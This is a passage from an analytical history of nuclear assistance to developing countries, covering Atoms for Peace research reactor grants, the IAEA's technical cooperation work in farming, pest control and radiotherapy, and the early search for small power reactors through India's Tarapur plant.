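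A few governments took help from both sides. Yugoslavia, which already had Soviet assistance with one reactor, obtained an American one through the IAEA in 1960 with a $200,000 grant.

Britain and Canada concentrated on fewer partners, and India benefited from both. Britain supplied enriched uranium for a 1 MW(th) reactor that Indian engineers had designed and built, and that had been running since 1956. Canada then helped India build a 30 MW(th) research reactor, and the United States sold the heavy water for it. This reactor was more powerful than all 12 American grant reactors in developing countries combined. It also produced the plutonium for India's nuclear explosion of 1974, as Distillations recounts, and later buyers of nuclear equipment faced harder terms as a result.

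### From agreement to working reactor

India got the most from this help. In October 1960 it invited bids for a 300 MW(e) power station near Bombay, the project that became Tarapur. Homi Sethna, who later chaired India's Atomic Energy Commission, called the original cooperation agreement "the bedrock on which our nuclear program has been built". But India could already design its own reactor by the mid-1950s. Foreign help sped up the work of an existing organisation, which few other poor countries had.

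Israel also trained its staff in advance. A team spent several months learning to run the same type of reactor at a grant-funded one in Munich. According to Lay's 1960 report, the American company that built the Israeli reactor called it the most successful of its many overseas installations. The company was not a neutral judge, but two years from grant to first operation was quick.

Colombia's research agreement with the United States took effect in July 1955, but the US government let it lapse in 1960, and Colombia received the grant for its 10-kilowatt reactor only in the scheme's last two years. The grant was a single payment, but the sister laboratory programme later gave Colombian staff a continuing link with an American laboratory.

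Ghana's attempt to get a research reactor took 33 years. On 28 February 1961 it signed an agreement with the Soviet Union for an atomic research centre near Accra. The promised reactor was to have a power of 2 MW(th), according to the Pulitzer Center. A profile of Ghana's Atomic Energy Commission on the website of UN-SPIDER, a United Nations programme, says the reactor was for research, training and making isotopes, with the longer-term hope that its staff would prepare the way for nuclear electricity. President Kwame Nkrumah laid a foundation stone at the site, Kwabenya, in November 1964. He said in a speech, published by the Ghanaian outlet MyJoyOnline, that the reactor should be in operation by 1966.

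All the reactor's parts had reached Accra by about 1965, according to the Russian Embassy in Ghana, which has an interest in showing that Moscow kept its promises. In February 1966 soldiers overthrew Nkrumah, and Ghana stopped work on its Soviet-assisted projects, including the reactor. The new government then asked the IAEA to finish the research centre.

The Soviet Union, which had advertised its help as free of conditions, objected to anyone else finishing the centre. In June 1966 the Politburo, the Soviet Communist Party's ruling committee, approved instructions for the Soviet representative in Vienna to tell the IAEA's Director General, Sigvard Eklund, that handing the work to any third party would violate the 1961 agreement. The representative was also to say that completion was "essentially impossible" without the Soviet organisations that had designed the centre (*Directive to the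 Soviet Representative, Vienna*, 1966, Wilson Center Digital Archive).

In 1976 Ghana asked the Soviet Union to resume work on its reactor, but again did not get one. It acquired a 30-kilowatt reactor from China in 1994, with the IAEA's help. This reactor has about one sixty-seventh the power of the Soviet design, and graduate students have used it for research in neutron physics and related fields. *Nuclear Energy in Ghana* (Foy and Bosman, 2021) says that the coup ended Ghana's pursuit of nuclear electricity and that interest was then largely dormant for some 30 years. Both claims need qualifying, because the Soviet reactor would have generated no electricity and the 1976 request suggests that Ghanaian officials still wanted it a decade after the coup. Economic ruin and political upheaval, which the paper rightly stresses, explain much of the delay, but so does Ghana's reliance on a single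 supplier for a half-built reactor.

### Why reactors were underused

In 1960, the State Department and AEC warned that in some countries "there will be a problem of using these new reactors fully," and the United States asked the IAEA to take this into account in its technical aid. In the same report, the two agencies judged the grants generally successful because research results were beginning to accumulate and most recipients had invested many times the value of the grant.

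They gave no operating hours or isotope output to support that verdict, and their main example of a productive reactor was in Munich. The point about investment also fits rich countries better than poor ones. Belgium's project cost almost 30 times its grant, but Thailand's and South Vietnam's cost little more than twice theirs. The report is good evidence that officials expected some reactors to sit idle much of the time, but it does not establish how many did.

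Staffing was one difficulty, since even a small teaching reactor needs about ten people. In the year to June 1960, about 260 foreigners took the AEC's formal courses. Trainees of all kinds that year came from 52 countries, so the courses trained about five people per country. On-the-job training added several times as many. Besides operators, a reactor needs physicists and chemists with experiments to run, so a country whose universities had few of either could have a working reactor but little use for it.

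Some projects ran late before they reached that stage. The State Department and AEC blamed poor organisation in the recipient countries and unrealistic timetables. They also said that American manufacturers had caused much of the delay in Japan, which lasted more than a year.

The grants paid towards construction, but recipients had to find money for salaries, spare parts and fuel rent every year afterwards. The failure of a plan for a shared Asian nuclear centre shows how hard this could be. By 1959 the United States had scaled the plan down to a cheaper version, but still concluded that Asian governments would not give the centre enough money. The Philippines hoped to build up a national programme with regional appeal instead.

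Equipment grants suited poor countries better than reactor grants, as the State Department and AEC recognised in 1959. They could pay for anything from a simple teaching tool to a full set of laboratory equipment, chosen to fit what a country already had. But the United States made only 26 equipment grants under Atoms for Peace, worth $2.7 million in total, less than a third of what it spent on reactor grants.

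Most reactors were also unlikely to earn enough to cover their costs. The Munich reactor tested materials, which is valuable in a country with an engineering industry to use the results. Isotopes had wider uses, but the market was small. According to GAO figures, the AEC's total foreign isotope sales never exceeded $1.4 million a year between 1961 and 1974. World demand was larger, because other producers also sold isotopes, but a new reactor in Bogotá or Bangkok would have competed with established suppliers for a modest trade, and its customers at home were a few hospitals and laboratories. Underuse of research reactors was still common in 2010.

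### Showpieces or preparation for nuclear power

Critics of the programme regard the reactors as showpieces that suppliers handed out for influence and recipients accepted for prestige. The suppliers' motives are well documented. The NRC says that sending experts allowed the United States to "curry favor with developing nations" and gave it leverage over IAEA policy. In 1960, the State Department and AEC began their summary of six years of Atoms for Peace with its contribution to American foreign policy at "relatively modest expenditure". The United States also used reactors for display, and 2.8 million people visited an American exhibit with a working reactor at an agricultural fair in New Delhi in the winter of 1959–60.

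However, a supplier's motives are little evidence of whether its gift was useful. Defenders reply that a country needs trained people to run a nuclear power station, and that a research reactor was the way to get them. Seaborg thought technical assistance would let developing peoples achieve in a short time what had taken others "a century or more". The later record gives this view some support. Of the 12 developing countries that received American reactor grants, five (Argentina, Brazil, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan) had working nuclear power stations by 2000.

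Three of the 12 (South Korea, South Vietnam and Indonesia) each received $350,000 towards a 100-kilowatt reactor from the same American manufacturer, General Atomic. South Korea went on to build a large nuclear industry, while neither Indonesia nor Vietnam had a nuclear power station by the end of the century. The research reactors cannot explain the difference, since all three were much the same. South Korea had fast-growing industry, a grid that could take large generating units, and lenders willing to finance them. Its research reactor probably helped by giving engineers somewhere to start, but it would have been of little use for nuclear power without those other conditions.

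Countries could train staff without a domestic reactor. The Israeli operators trained in Munich, and thousands of other people trained at American laboratories. For a country with no early prospect of a power station, fellowships and laboratory equipment would often have been a better use of money than a reactor. Reactors made most sense where a government already had scientists to use them and was prepared to pay for them every year.

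By the early 1970s the AEC had largely left new assistance to the IAEA. When the Nixon administration reviewed Atoms for Peace, officials described the AEC's own assistance programmes as "essentially moribund".

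## Medicine, farming and other technical cooperation since 1958

The IAEA had been providing experts, equipment and fellowships to developing countries for more than a decade by the time the AEC left new assistance to it. It began in 1958 with about $125,000, half the target its first General Conference had set. That sum included $2.01 from a New York schoolboy and his classmates, according to Waller's *Managing the Nuclear Dilemma* (2007), an article by one of the agency's deputy directors general. The first year's programme consisted entirely of 218 fellowships. By the end of 1959, teams of specialists had visited 40 countries to look for ways to use nuclear techniques.

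Fischer writes that nuclear electricity was a distant prospect for most developing members in 1958 and remained one in 1997. The aid programme had played no direct part in building any power station. According to the IAEA's *Technical Cooperation Report for 2024* (2025), the agency spent €116 million in its four regions in 2024. About €4 million of that went to energy, which includes planning for nuclear power, and far more went to health and farming.

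### From request to project

Governments initiate projects. In each country, a national liaison officer helps hospitals, universities and ministries turn their ideas into short outlines for the IAEA. An agency official helps the country develop the outline into a full design, and technical staff appraise it. The agency's board of 35 governments approves the programme for two years at a time. For the 2028–2029 cycle, the IAEA asked for outlines by 31 May 2026, 19 months before the cycle opens.

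The proposal should fit a short list of priorities that the country and the agency have agreed on in advance. The agency introduced these lists in the 1990s. Before that, Fischer says, delegations arrived at the annual conference with a "shopping list" of often unrelated requests. The agency also advises governments to budget for roughly what they received in the previous cycle. This keeps proposals realistic but tends to preserve the existing distribution of aid.

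Once the board has approved a project, the agency hires the experts, buys the equipment and finds places for the trainees. In 2024 it spent €62.6 million on people and €74.8 million on purchases. Fellowships are often the slowest part because the host country's government has to accept each trainee, and 18-month delays were common in the 1990s. In June 2026 the G-77 and China (2026), a bloc of developing countries, were still complaining to the board about visa restrictions and refusals to supply equipment.

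Recipients must also promise not to use the aid for nuclear weapons or any other nuclear explosive. The board adopted that wording in 1979, five years after India set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion. India refused to sign and has taken little part since. In 2024 it had no national projects, and its share of regional activities came to about €68,000. Argentina also withdrew but returned in 1991.

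### Why the fund is voluntary

Members must pay their share of the IAEA's regular budget. Under the Statute, that money is not, in principle, available for aid to individual countries, though it does pay the staff who run the aid programme. The projects depend mainly on the Technical Cooperation Fund, to which members give what they choose. The agency sets an annual target for the fund and asks each member for a share based on its regular dues.

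Developing countries have repeatedly tried to make these payments compulsory. Egypt proposed it in March 1980 with India's support, but the United States, the Soviet Union, Western Europe, Australia and Japan resisted. Working groups in 1980 and 1992 failed to agree. A compulsory fund would have given poor countries a more predictable income, but the main donors would have lost much of their control over its size.

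Since 1976 donors have also been able to pay for individual projects, chosen from sound proposals that the agency has identified but cannot afford. Fischer notes that this let donors favour countries that had joined the NPT, which the agency could not do in its own programme. In 2024 this and other money from outside the fund, which the agency calls extrabudgetary, came to €34 million, nearly three-quarters of it from the United States and Japan.

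The fund used to fall far short of its target. In 1959 members paid $875,000 of a planned $1.5 million, or 58%. They paid 95% in 2024 and 99.6% in 2025. But the G-77 and China noted that the programme's total new resources and new extrabudgetary money both fell in 2025. In 2024, 50 of 177 members, including Spain, paid nothing into that year's fund, while Cameroon paid more than five times its share.

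Trouble in the regular budget can affect the programme even when the fund is full. In June 2026, Director General Rafael Grossi warned that the agency would be unable to meet its legal obligations unless significant payments arrived soon. *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026), a commentary reposted by nuclear-news, blames late dues from the United States and China.

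### How much, and for whom

The programme has grown a great deal, though these figures from Fischer and the IAEA do not allow for inflation:

| Year | Resources available |
|---|---|
| 1960 | $2.5 million |
| 1980 | $20.9 million |
| 1989 | $50.1 million |
| 1995 | $63.4 million |
| 2015 | €78.9 million |
| 2024 | €135.4 million |

Fischer also gives a figure of $83.3 million for the 1995 programme and does not reconcile the two figures. Actual spending in 2024 was €137.3 million, less than the cost of Jordan's one research reactor. According to the IAEA, the programme supported 151 countries and territories that year, 36 of them among the least developed. An even split would have given each about €0.9 million.

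The agency has never split the money evenly. By 1976 it had helped 98 countries, but only 16 had received more than $1 million in total, and 36 had received less than $250,000. Between 1986 and 1996, 20 countries received over $6 million each and 31 received under $1 million. Eighteen of those 20 were running or building research reactors. Only two of the 20, Bangladesh and Tanzania, were among the least developed countries.

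Aid went to countries with laboratories because they could use it. An instrument is of little value after the visiting expert leaves unless someone local can run and repair it, and the agency judged requests on technical soundness. A country with an atomic energy commission also had an office whose staff knew what to ask for. Regional projects partly offset the disadvantage of countries without laboratories. In the Sahel, for instance, the agency used isotopes to trace underground water for several countries, including some that could not yet take part in the scientific work.

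The fund still gives most to countries with established nuclear institutions. Its largest national programmes in 2024 were in Argentina (€1.6 million), Jamaica (€1.5 million), Pakistan and Brazil (€1.2 million each), all of which have reactors. But when extrabudgetary money is included, Malawi, one of the least developed countries, received the most for national projects (€5.3 million), followed by Kenya (€3.3 million). Only about €0.3 million of Malawi's total came from the fund. The rest was extrabudgetary, which the G-77 and China say cannot be a reliable source of funding.

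Governments could direct aid from the United Nations' general development programme to any sector, so their use of it gives some idea of how much they valued nuclear projects. In 1965 the programme put $1.3 million into the IAEA's projects, slightly more than the agency did. By 1995 the programme's contribution was still only $1.4 million, while the agency's had reached $60.3 million. Fischer's explanation is that national planners often knew little about nuclear techniques and that health, education and farming ministries had more influence. That is plausible, but some planners may have had better uses for the money.

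### Crop varieties

Plant breeders need variation to select from, and radiation creates it. A breeder exposes seed to X-rays or to gamma rays from cobalt-60, at a dose that alters the DNA but leaves many of the plants alive. Most of the changes are useless or harmful. Many of the useful ones are recessive, so they stay hidden until a plant inherits two copies. To find them, the breeder lets the treated plants fertilise themselves and examines the offspring. At most about one in four offspring will show a given recessive trait, so the chance of missing it among n offspring is at least (3/4)^n, or about 24% with five plants and 6% with ten. The breeder then spends years on selection and field trials.

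Since 1964 the IAEA and the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), the UN's farming agency, have run a joint division for this work. Their register lists more than 3,400 plant varieties that breeders have produced by using radiation or other methods to cause mutations. This is a count of released varieties, so it does not show how widely farmers grew them or how much better they were than ordinary varieties.

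India's Sharbati Sonora wheat shows how hard it can be to establish a benefit. In the 1960s Indian breeders irradiated a red-grained Mexican wheat and obtained the amber grain that Indian consumers preferred. Supporters said it also contained more protein. Others disputed this and questioned whether the wheat was a realistic answer to malnutrition, according to an E-International Relations review of the historian Jacob Darwin Hamblin's *The Wretched Atom* (2021). The review also mentions American studies that found no significant difference between the effects of X-rays and atomic sources on plant growth. The breeders might therefore have been able to use an X-ray machine instead of isotopes.

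The IAEA can claim little credit for Sharbati Sonora, because breeders at an Indian institute developed it. The agency contributed more clearly through training and cooperation. Under a regional agreement that began in 1972, researchers from India and Pakistan worked together on new food crops. The agency's current food programme, Atoms4Food, is another joint effort with the FAO. In June 2026 the G-77 and China welcomed the programme's aims and said they looked forward to its "effective implementation", which suggests that it had few results to praise yet.

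### Sterile insects

Technicians breed the pest in a factory to produce enough sterile males for release. The method works only above a certain ratio of sterile males to wild ones. Suppose N wild males and S sterile ones compete equally for mates, and the wild population would otherwise multiply by R in each generation. Fertile matings make up N/(N + S) of the total, so the next generation has R × N × N/(N + S) wild males. That is smaller than N only if S is more than (R − 1) times N. A pest that multiplies fivefold therefore requires more than four sterile males for each wild one. If there are 1 million wild males of this pest and 9 million sterile males are released in every generation, the wild males fall to 500,000, then to about 132,000, 9,500 and 50. With only 3 million sterile males, the number of wild males grows to 1.25 million in the next generation.

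Unlike insecticide, the method becomes more effective as the pest becomes rarer. Campaigns therefore usually begin by reducing the wild population with insecticide or traps. They also need a way to keep new insects out.

The New World screwworm, a fly whose larvae eat the flesh of living animals, invaded Libya in 1988. Inspectors recorded more than 12,000 cases in 1990. Aircraft then released over a billion sterile flies, and the last case was in April 1991. Libya's neighbours benefited too, including those that did nothing. Fischer counts this among the IAEA's achievements, but the agency deserves only part of the credit, because the FAO led the campaign, the flies came from a factory in Mexico, and inspectors in Libya were also treating wounded animals.

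Tanzania, with the IAEA's help, had a similar success against the tsetse fly on Unguja, the main island of Zanzibar. The fly spreads a wasting disease among cattle. Releases of sterile males began in 1994, after years of insecticide treatment, and trappers caught the last wild fly in 1996. The sea kept new flies from arriving. The result is much harder to repeat on the mainland, where flies can move back in from neighbouring areas.

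### Radiotherapy

Radiotherapy kills cancer cells by damaging their DNA. Healthy tissue usually recovers between doses better than cancer does, so hospitals commonly spread the treatment over several weeks. The beam comes from cobalt-60 or from a linear accelerator, a machine that fires electrons at a metal target to make X-rays. An accelerator needs steady electricity and skilled engineers. A cobalt machine is simpler, but its source loses half its strength in about 5.3 years. A dose that takes two minutes with fresh cobalt takes nearly four after five years and more than seven after ten. A hospital that cannot pay for a new source will therefore treat fewer patients each year.

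About half of all cancer patients need radiotherapy at some stage, and planners commonly allow one machine for every 450 patients treated a year. A country with 20,000 new cases a year therefore needs about 22 machines. One donated machine would save some lives there but meet less than 5% of the need.

When the IAEA launched its cancer programme, Rays of Hope, in 2022, about 20 African countries had no radiotherapy. In June 2026 the G-77 and China were still asking for help for countries that lacked it. The programme now works in every region and has 18 "anchor centres", which train staff from other countries. Eleven of these centres are in countries that belong to the G-77 and China. The agency's cancer work also includes single installations outside Rays of Hope. In July 2026 the agency and Syria opened a unit at a Damascus hospital for brachytherapy, in which doctors place a radioactive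 source inside or beside a tumour (Eyon, 2026, *Syria, IAEA inaugurate brachytherapy system at al-Biruni Hospital in Damascus*).

Some of the most useful help costs little. Since 1969 the IAEA and the World Health Organization have posted small radiation detectors to hospitals. The hospitals expose the detectors to a stated dose and send them back for measurement. In the early years about half of the beams checked were within 5% of the stated dose, and more recently over 90% have been. Newer machines account for some of this improvement, but the IAEA can fairly claim a large share because it found the errors and helped hospitals correct them.

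### What evaluators found

The agency set up a unit in 1983 to evaluate its own projects. In 1987 an internal evaluation of 63 projects concluded that they were helping to transfer technology. The two most common problems were arranging suitable training and finding enough local staff. The conclusion about technology transfer does not show that the projects raised harvests or cured patients.

The IAEA's coordinated research, in which laboratories in rich and poor countries work on the same problem and meet to compare results, also won praise from outside the agency. In 1991 the UN's Joint Inspection Unit, which monitors UN agencies, called it "perhaps the most important co-operative effort" in the UN system. But the inspectors were praising the cooperation, and their praise is little evidence of its effect on farms and hospitals.

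The agency's reforms suggest that many earlier projects had not produced results beyond the laboratory. In 1993 the board approved the first 12 "Model Projects", which had to meet a real national need, involve the people who would use the results, and use nuclear technology only where it had a distinct advantage. Fischer explains that the aim was to get a better crop to farmers, whereas an older project might have ended with a scientific paper. Measuring results is still a concern. In a June 2026 statement to the IAEA board, EU member states noted the agency's efforts to assess results with "verifiable and transparent indicators".

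Training is easier to document. By the end of 1996 the agency had helped to train more than 19,000 people through fellowships. However, the recipient governments paid most of the trainees' salaries for the rest of their careers, and the number does not show how many stayed in the field or the country.

### Whose purposes the programme served

Hamblin is much more critical of these promises. He argues in *The Wretched Atom* that civilian nuclear technology was a tool of state power that worked by exploiting poor countries' hopes and their fears of hunger, disease and drought. By his account, the United States was steering India, Brazil and Argentina towards nuclear uses in farming and medicine as early as the 1940s, partly to keep them from competing for uranium and other minerals it wanted for weapons. Isotopes were also cheap for it to share because they were by-products of its weapons industry.

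Most countries wanted power plants, Hamblin writes in *The Wretched Atom* (Rorotoko, 2023), a summary of his book. Critics at the time complained of a colonial division between "white" atomic energy for electricity and "colored" atomic energy for farming and medicine. Hamblin thinks that Washington became more willing to offer power reactors after China's first nuclear test in 1964, when it wanted to give other countries reasons to forgo the bomb. The reactors also created dependence. He quotes Henry Kissinger's hope of giving oil-producing states "a flow of benefits" that they "won't want to lose".

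Hamblin is persuasive on motives. American officials wrote down their political aims for Atoms for Peace, and Fischer, a far more sympathetic writer, says that rich countries supported larger aid targets partly to make safeguards spending more acceptable to poor ones. The charge that Washington withheld power plants is weaker for the early years. Hamblin points out that the United States made its offer before it had built a civilian nuclear power plant. It therefore could not have supplied a proven one to India or Brazil in 1954.

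Most technical cooperation also created little dependence. A plant breeder who has learned to irradiate seed can carry on without the teacher, while a country that buys a power reactor may need foreign fuel for decades. India largely left the IAEA's programme in 1979 and kept its own nuclear industry. Radiotherapy is an intermediate case because hospitals with imported machines need parts and sometimes fresh cobalt from abroad.

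The favourable review of Hamblin's book in E-International Relations calls nuclear power "a piece of weapon", which goes further than the evidence here supports. It acknowledges that the book is mainly about the promoters but praises Hamblin for showing that recipients pushed back. Japan, for example, bought power technology from Britain in 1957 after Washington proved reluctant to share it. Hamblin says in his summary that governments took up the promise for their own purposes, including energy independence, economic modernisation and hiding bomb programmes.

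Scientists from developing countries also had their own aims and sometimes shaped what the agency did. The Pakistani physicist Abdus Salam led the campaign for an international centre where researchers from poor countries could keep up with their field without emigrating. The centre opened in Trieste in 1964 under the IAEA, and Italy paid most of its costs. Salam arranged for associates to return three times over six years, for up to three months each time. By the 1990s the centre was receiving about 4,000 scientists a year.

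## The search for small power plants and the first purchases, 1957 to 1972

In 1958 the IAEA's General Conference asked for a study of small power reactors and the countries that might use them. Grids in those countries were mostly too small for the reactors that manufacturers could build economically, and the agency spent decades looking for a reactor that was both small and cheap. Meanwhile, India, Pakistan and Argentina became the first developing countries outside Eastern Europe to order nuclear power plants. All three chose plants far larger than those the agency had originally considered small.

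### Why a small grid needs a small unit

A grid has to match supply and demand from second to second. If a large generating unit suddenly shuts down, the others have to carry its load, and they slow down. The grid's frequency then falls below its normal level, which in many countries is 50 cycles per second, or hertz (Hz). At about 47 to 47.5 Hz, most generators disconnect to prevent damage, and the whole system can lose power.

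The IAEA's *Introducing Nuclear Power Plants into Electrical Power Systems of Limited Capacity* (1987) gives the example of a 900 MW(e) reactor tripping on a weak grid that has 6,000 MW of installed capacity, of which 4,000 MW is running. Demand on this grid drops by 280 MW for each hertz of frequency lost, partly because motors slow down. The frequency therefore falls by 900/280, or 3.2 Hz, from 50 Hz to 46.8 Hz. The grid collapses unless automatic switches cut off a large share of customers at once.

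In a 500 MW grid with the same proportions, about 335 MW would be running, and demand would fall by about 23 MW for each hertz the frequency dropped. Losing a 50 MW unit would take the frequency down to about 47.9 Hz, which the grid would just survive. Losing a 100 MW unit would take it to about 45.7 Hz. On these assumptions, the largest safe unit is about 12% of installed capacity, close to the planners' rule of thumb of 10%. Fast-reacting spare generators or a strong line to a neighbouring grid would raise the limit, but both cost money.

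A reactor is also harder for a grid to accommodate than a coal plant. It needs a reliable outside power supply for its pumps and other equipment even when it is shut down, so a blackout is a safety problem. Reactors cooled by ordinary water stop for four to eight weeks every 12 to 18 months to refuel, and other sources have to replace their output. Canadian heavy water reactors refuel while running, but operators must bring them back to about 65% power within 30 to 45 minutes of a sudden shutdown. Otherwise xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, builds up and keeps them off for the next 36 hours.

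By 1987, units of up to 1,300 MW(e) had worked well on strong grids, while units of only 220 MW(e) had had severe problems on weak ones. Keeping a unit below a tenth of the grid's capacity therefore did not guarantee that it would run well if voltage and frequency were already unstable.

### What a small reactor costs

Engineers often assume that the cost of a plant rises with its size to some power n, where n is less than one. One physical reason is that the cost of a vessel depends roughly on its surface area, while its capacity depends on its volume. Cost per kilowatt then varies with size to the power n − 1. If n is 0.6, a 50 MW unit costs 12 to the power 0.4, or about 2.7 times, as much per kilowatt as a 600 MW unit. The 0.6 is only illustrative, and the result changes a good deal with the exponent:

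| Exponent n | Cost per kilowatt at 50 MW, relative to 600 MW |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4.4 times |
| 0.6 | 2.7 times |
| 0.8 | 1.6 times |
| 1.0 | the same |

*Theory and Evidence for Using the Economy-of-Scale Law in Power Plant Economics* (Phung, 1987) reports that most engineering studies put the scaling exponent n between 0.4 and 0.6 for nuclear plants and between 0.7 and 0.9 for coal plants. Small plants of both types therefore cost more per kilowatt than large ones, but the difference was much greater for nuclear plants. The exponents were estimated for plants of 400 to 1,000 MW(e), and Phung doubts that a single value can hold from 100 to 1,300 MW(e), so the figures for 50 MW are rough.

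Economists who later examined the actual costs of American plants found far less benefit from size. *Power plant economy of scale and cost trends* reports an earlier analysis that found no economy of scale in nuclear units finished before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and only a weak one (n of about 0.81) in later units. Phung attributes the difference to interest, inflation and changing regulations, which engineers had left out and which heavily affected the big units of the 1970s. The planners of the 1960s may well have overestimated the gain from going from 600 to 1,000 MW. But these studies offer little evidence about 50 MW reactors, because hardly anybody was building them commercially.

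The IAEA's *Assistance to Less Developed Countries with the Production of Nuclear Power* (1959) estimated that, for one type of reactor, shrinking the unit from 50 MW to 5 MW made its electricity 2.3 times as expensive, which implies that total cost rose with capacity to the power of about 0.64. Running the plant at 20% of capacity instead of 80% tripled the cost of electricity, and doubling the yearly financing charges from 7% to 14% raised it by a little over 40%. Together, the three disadvantages made electricity about ten times as expensive. The agency called these figures educated guesses, but they suggest that nuclear electricity would be expensive under the conditions likely in a poor country with a small, lightly used grid.

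Speakers at a conference in Vienna in September 1960 explained the cost penalty for small reactors, according to the IAEA's *Prospects for Small and Medium Power Reactors*. Shielding, containment, fuel-handling machinery, control equipment and the operating staff all have a minimum practical size. More neutrons leak out of a small core, so its fuel has to be more highly enriched and does not last as long. One study found that electricity from a 10 MW(e) nuclear plant in the United States would cost 0.9 to 1.8 cents per kilowatt-hour more than electricity from a coal plant of the same size, but only 0.2 to 0.6 cents more at 100 MW(e).

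### The agency's search

The IAEA set 50 MW(e) as the upper limit for its first studies, and called the figure arbitrary. It wrote to all its members to ask whether they wanted to take part in a survey of their power needs. By August 1959, 35 had replied, and 20 of them said yes. The 20 included Italy and Finland as well as Burma, Ceylon and Tunisia. The more industrialised countries already had sizeable grids and were more interested in larger units.

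*Nuclear Power for Under-Developed Areas*, a 1959 IAEA article, describes a vicious circle in which industry did not develop for lack of power, and nobody built power stations for lack of industry. In many developing countries, demand for electricity outside the big cities came in small pockets separated by long stretches of countryside. A small reactor seemed to suit such places, particularly where coal or oil had to come a long way.

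Experts disagreed about how soon a small power plant would be available. Sir Edwin Plowden, the British delegate, told the 1958 General Conference that nobody had designed a small reactor that could supply power economically. He wanted the agency to concentrate on training in the meantime. Bhabha argued at Geneva the same year that conditions in some poor areas already favoured nuclear power. Both could be right, since Bhabha was thinking of particular places and India had several large cities.

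The IAEA thought that a reactor for a less developed area should be of a proven design, but at the time only about a dozen nuclear power plants existed, in four countries. In 1960 Hubert de Laboulaye, one of the agency's deputy directors general, suggested that manufacturers could improve their technology more cheaply by building a series of small reactors than a few big ones, and that they should put them where electricity was scarce and expensive. That would have given poor countries plants early, but also exposed them to the faults of early plants. The agency had no money to build any itself. Its Preparatory Commission had proposed a special programme of donor-funded reactors, but Fischer writes that nothing came of it.

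Between 1961 and 1963 the staff moved on to studying individual countries, namely the Philippines, Yugoslavia, Pakistan, South Korea and Thailand. The IAEA's *Prospects of nuclear power in the Philippines* concluded that two 100 MW units near Manila, opening in 1967 and 1968, might compete over their lifetime with an oil-fired station of the same size. This was one of the more encouraging results, but it depended on units twice the agency's original size limit. Under the one-tenth rule, each would have needed a grid of about 1,000 MW.

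The plants classed as "small" grew larger over time. In 1968 and 1969 the IAEA surveyed the market for plants of 100 to 500 MW(e) and found that developing countries expected to install 20,000 to 25,000 MW(e) of nuclear capacity between 1970 and 1980. By the mid-1980s its studies covered plants of up to 600 MW(e). The agency later conceded that some 20 years of effort to bring small and medium reactors to market had produced no "significant results". The mismatch between reactor size and grid size persists. Reactors sold as small today are likely to be 150 to 400 MW each, while the Energy for Growth Hub puts Niger's entire installed capacity at about 500 MW.

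### The Oyster Creek bid

In December 1963 the American company General Electric offered to build a nuclear plant of more than 500 MW(e) at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, at a price that would make it competitive with any coal or oil plant. The bid surprised the industry, because until then the main question about nuclear electricity had been whether it could compete at all. By 1967 American utilities had ordered more than 50 power reactors, with more total capacity than all the coal and oil plants ordered in the country over the same period.

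Forecasts rose with the orders. In 1962 forecasters expected the United States to have 40,000 MW(e) of nuclear capacity in 1980, and by 1967 they expected 145,000 MW(e), according to figures Goodman and Krymm collected. But General Electric had offered Oyster Creek at a fixed price, and it lost money on the plants it sold on such terms in these years. Its bid was therefore much weaker evidence of what a reactor cost to build than of what the company would charge to gain a foothold in the market.

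The boom helped developing countries by making nuclear power look like a normal commercial choice and giving them designs with a growing record of operation. But *Surveying the Market*, a 1972 IAEA article, points out that it also drew manufacturers towards the largest units their home grids could take. Under the one-tenth rule, a 600 MW(e) unit needed a grid of about 6,000 MW, which few developing countries had. In 1969 the IAEA expected less than 5% of the world's nuclear capacity in 1980 to be outside the main industrial countries.

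Some promoters looked for other uses that could justify a big reactor in a dry, poor region. In the 1960s American officials proposed plants to generate electricity and desalt sea water for irrigation. They discussed one to supply both Egypt and Israel, and planned another with Mexico near the Gulf of California. Fischer records that the estimated cost of the water in the Mexican study was about six US cents per cubic metre, even on favourable assumptions, when large-scale farms could afford one or two. The only plant built was a smaller Soviet one on the Caspian Sea.

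### Tarapur, KANUPP and Atucha 1

The first three buyers ordered very different plants:

| Plant | Supplier | Size | Contract | In service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarapur, India | General Electric (US) | 2 × 200 MW(e) | 1964 | 1969 |
| KANUPP, Pakistan | Canadian General Electric | 137 MW(e) | 1965 | 1972 |
| Atucha 1, Argentina | Siemens (West Germany) | about 320 MW(e) | 1968 | 1974 |

General Electric won the contract for Tarapur, near Bombay, with two boiling water reactors, which use enriched uranium. Splitting the station into two units halved the largest sudden loss of power the grid had to withstand, so by the one-tenth rule the grid needed about 2,000 MW of capacity instead of 4,000.

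The $71.8 million American loan, which ran for 40 years at 0.75% interest, made the project affordable. At 6% interest, the yearly repayments would have been more than twice as large. Tarapur was therefore a poor test of whether nuclear electricity could cover its costs in India at commercial interest rates. American politicians were also thinking of exporters. In a September 1963 letter included in the hearings of the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, Senator Albert Gore asked whether Indian law might restrict imports of equipment for the station.

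A press report from Karachi that year, reprinted as Dawn's *India now planning to become nuclear power*, valued the station at $100 million and gave its completion date as mid-1967. In November 1966 the government told the Lok Sabha (1966), the lower house of India's parliament, that the station would cost about 645 million rupees and its first load of fuel another 180 million, a total of about $110 million at the exchange rate then. General Electric and its Indian affiliate were due 660 million rupees, of which 408 million was in foreign currency. India had devalued the rupee in June. If the entire foreign-currency portion was converted at the new rate, the devaluation alone added about 150 million rupees to the bill, although the price in dollars had not changed.

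The other 38% of the companies' bill was payable in rupees, which roughly indicates how much of their work took place in India. General Electric had a turnkey contract, meaning that it delivered a complete working plant. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi confirmed to the Lok Sabha (1967) that this included the design. One member, M. M. Das, had complained the year before that a turnkey contract gave Indian engineers very little chance to learn from the installation. His objection was fair, since India had already designed its own research reactor.

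Tarapur opened more than two years late. The Estimates Committee (1969), which examined public spending for parliament, listed hairline cracks and failures in the switchyard, where the station connects to the grid, among the causes. In the year to March 1971 the station generated about 2.4 billion kilowatt-hours, a capacity factor of nearly 70%, but its output was uneven in the following years. Its operators later cut the rating of each unit from 200 to 160 MW(e), according to World Nuclear News' *World's oldest operating nuclear units back on India's grid*. Both units are back in use after a shutdown for repairs that began in 2020.

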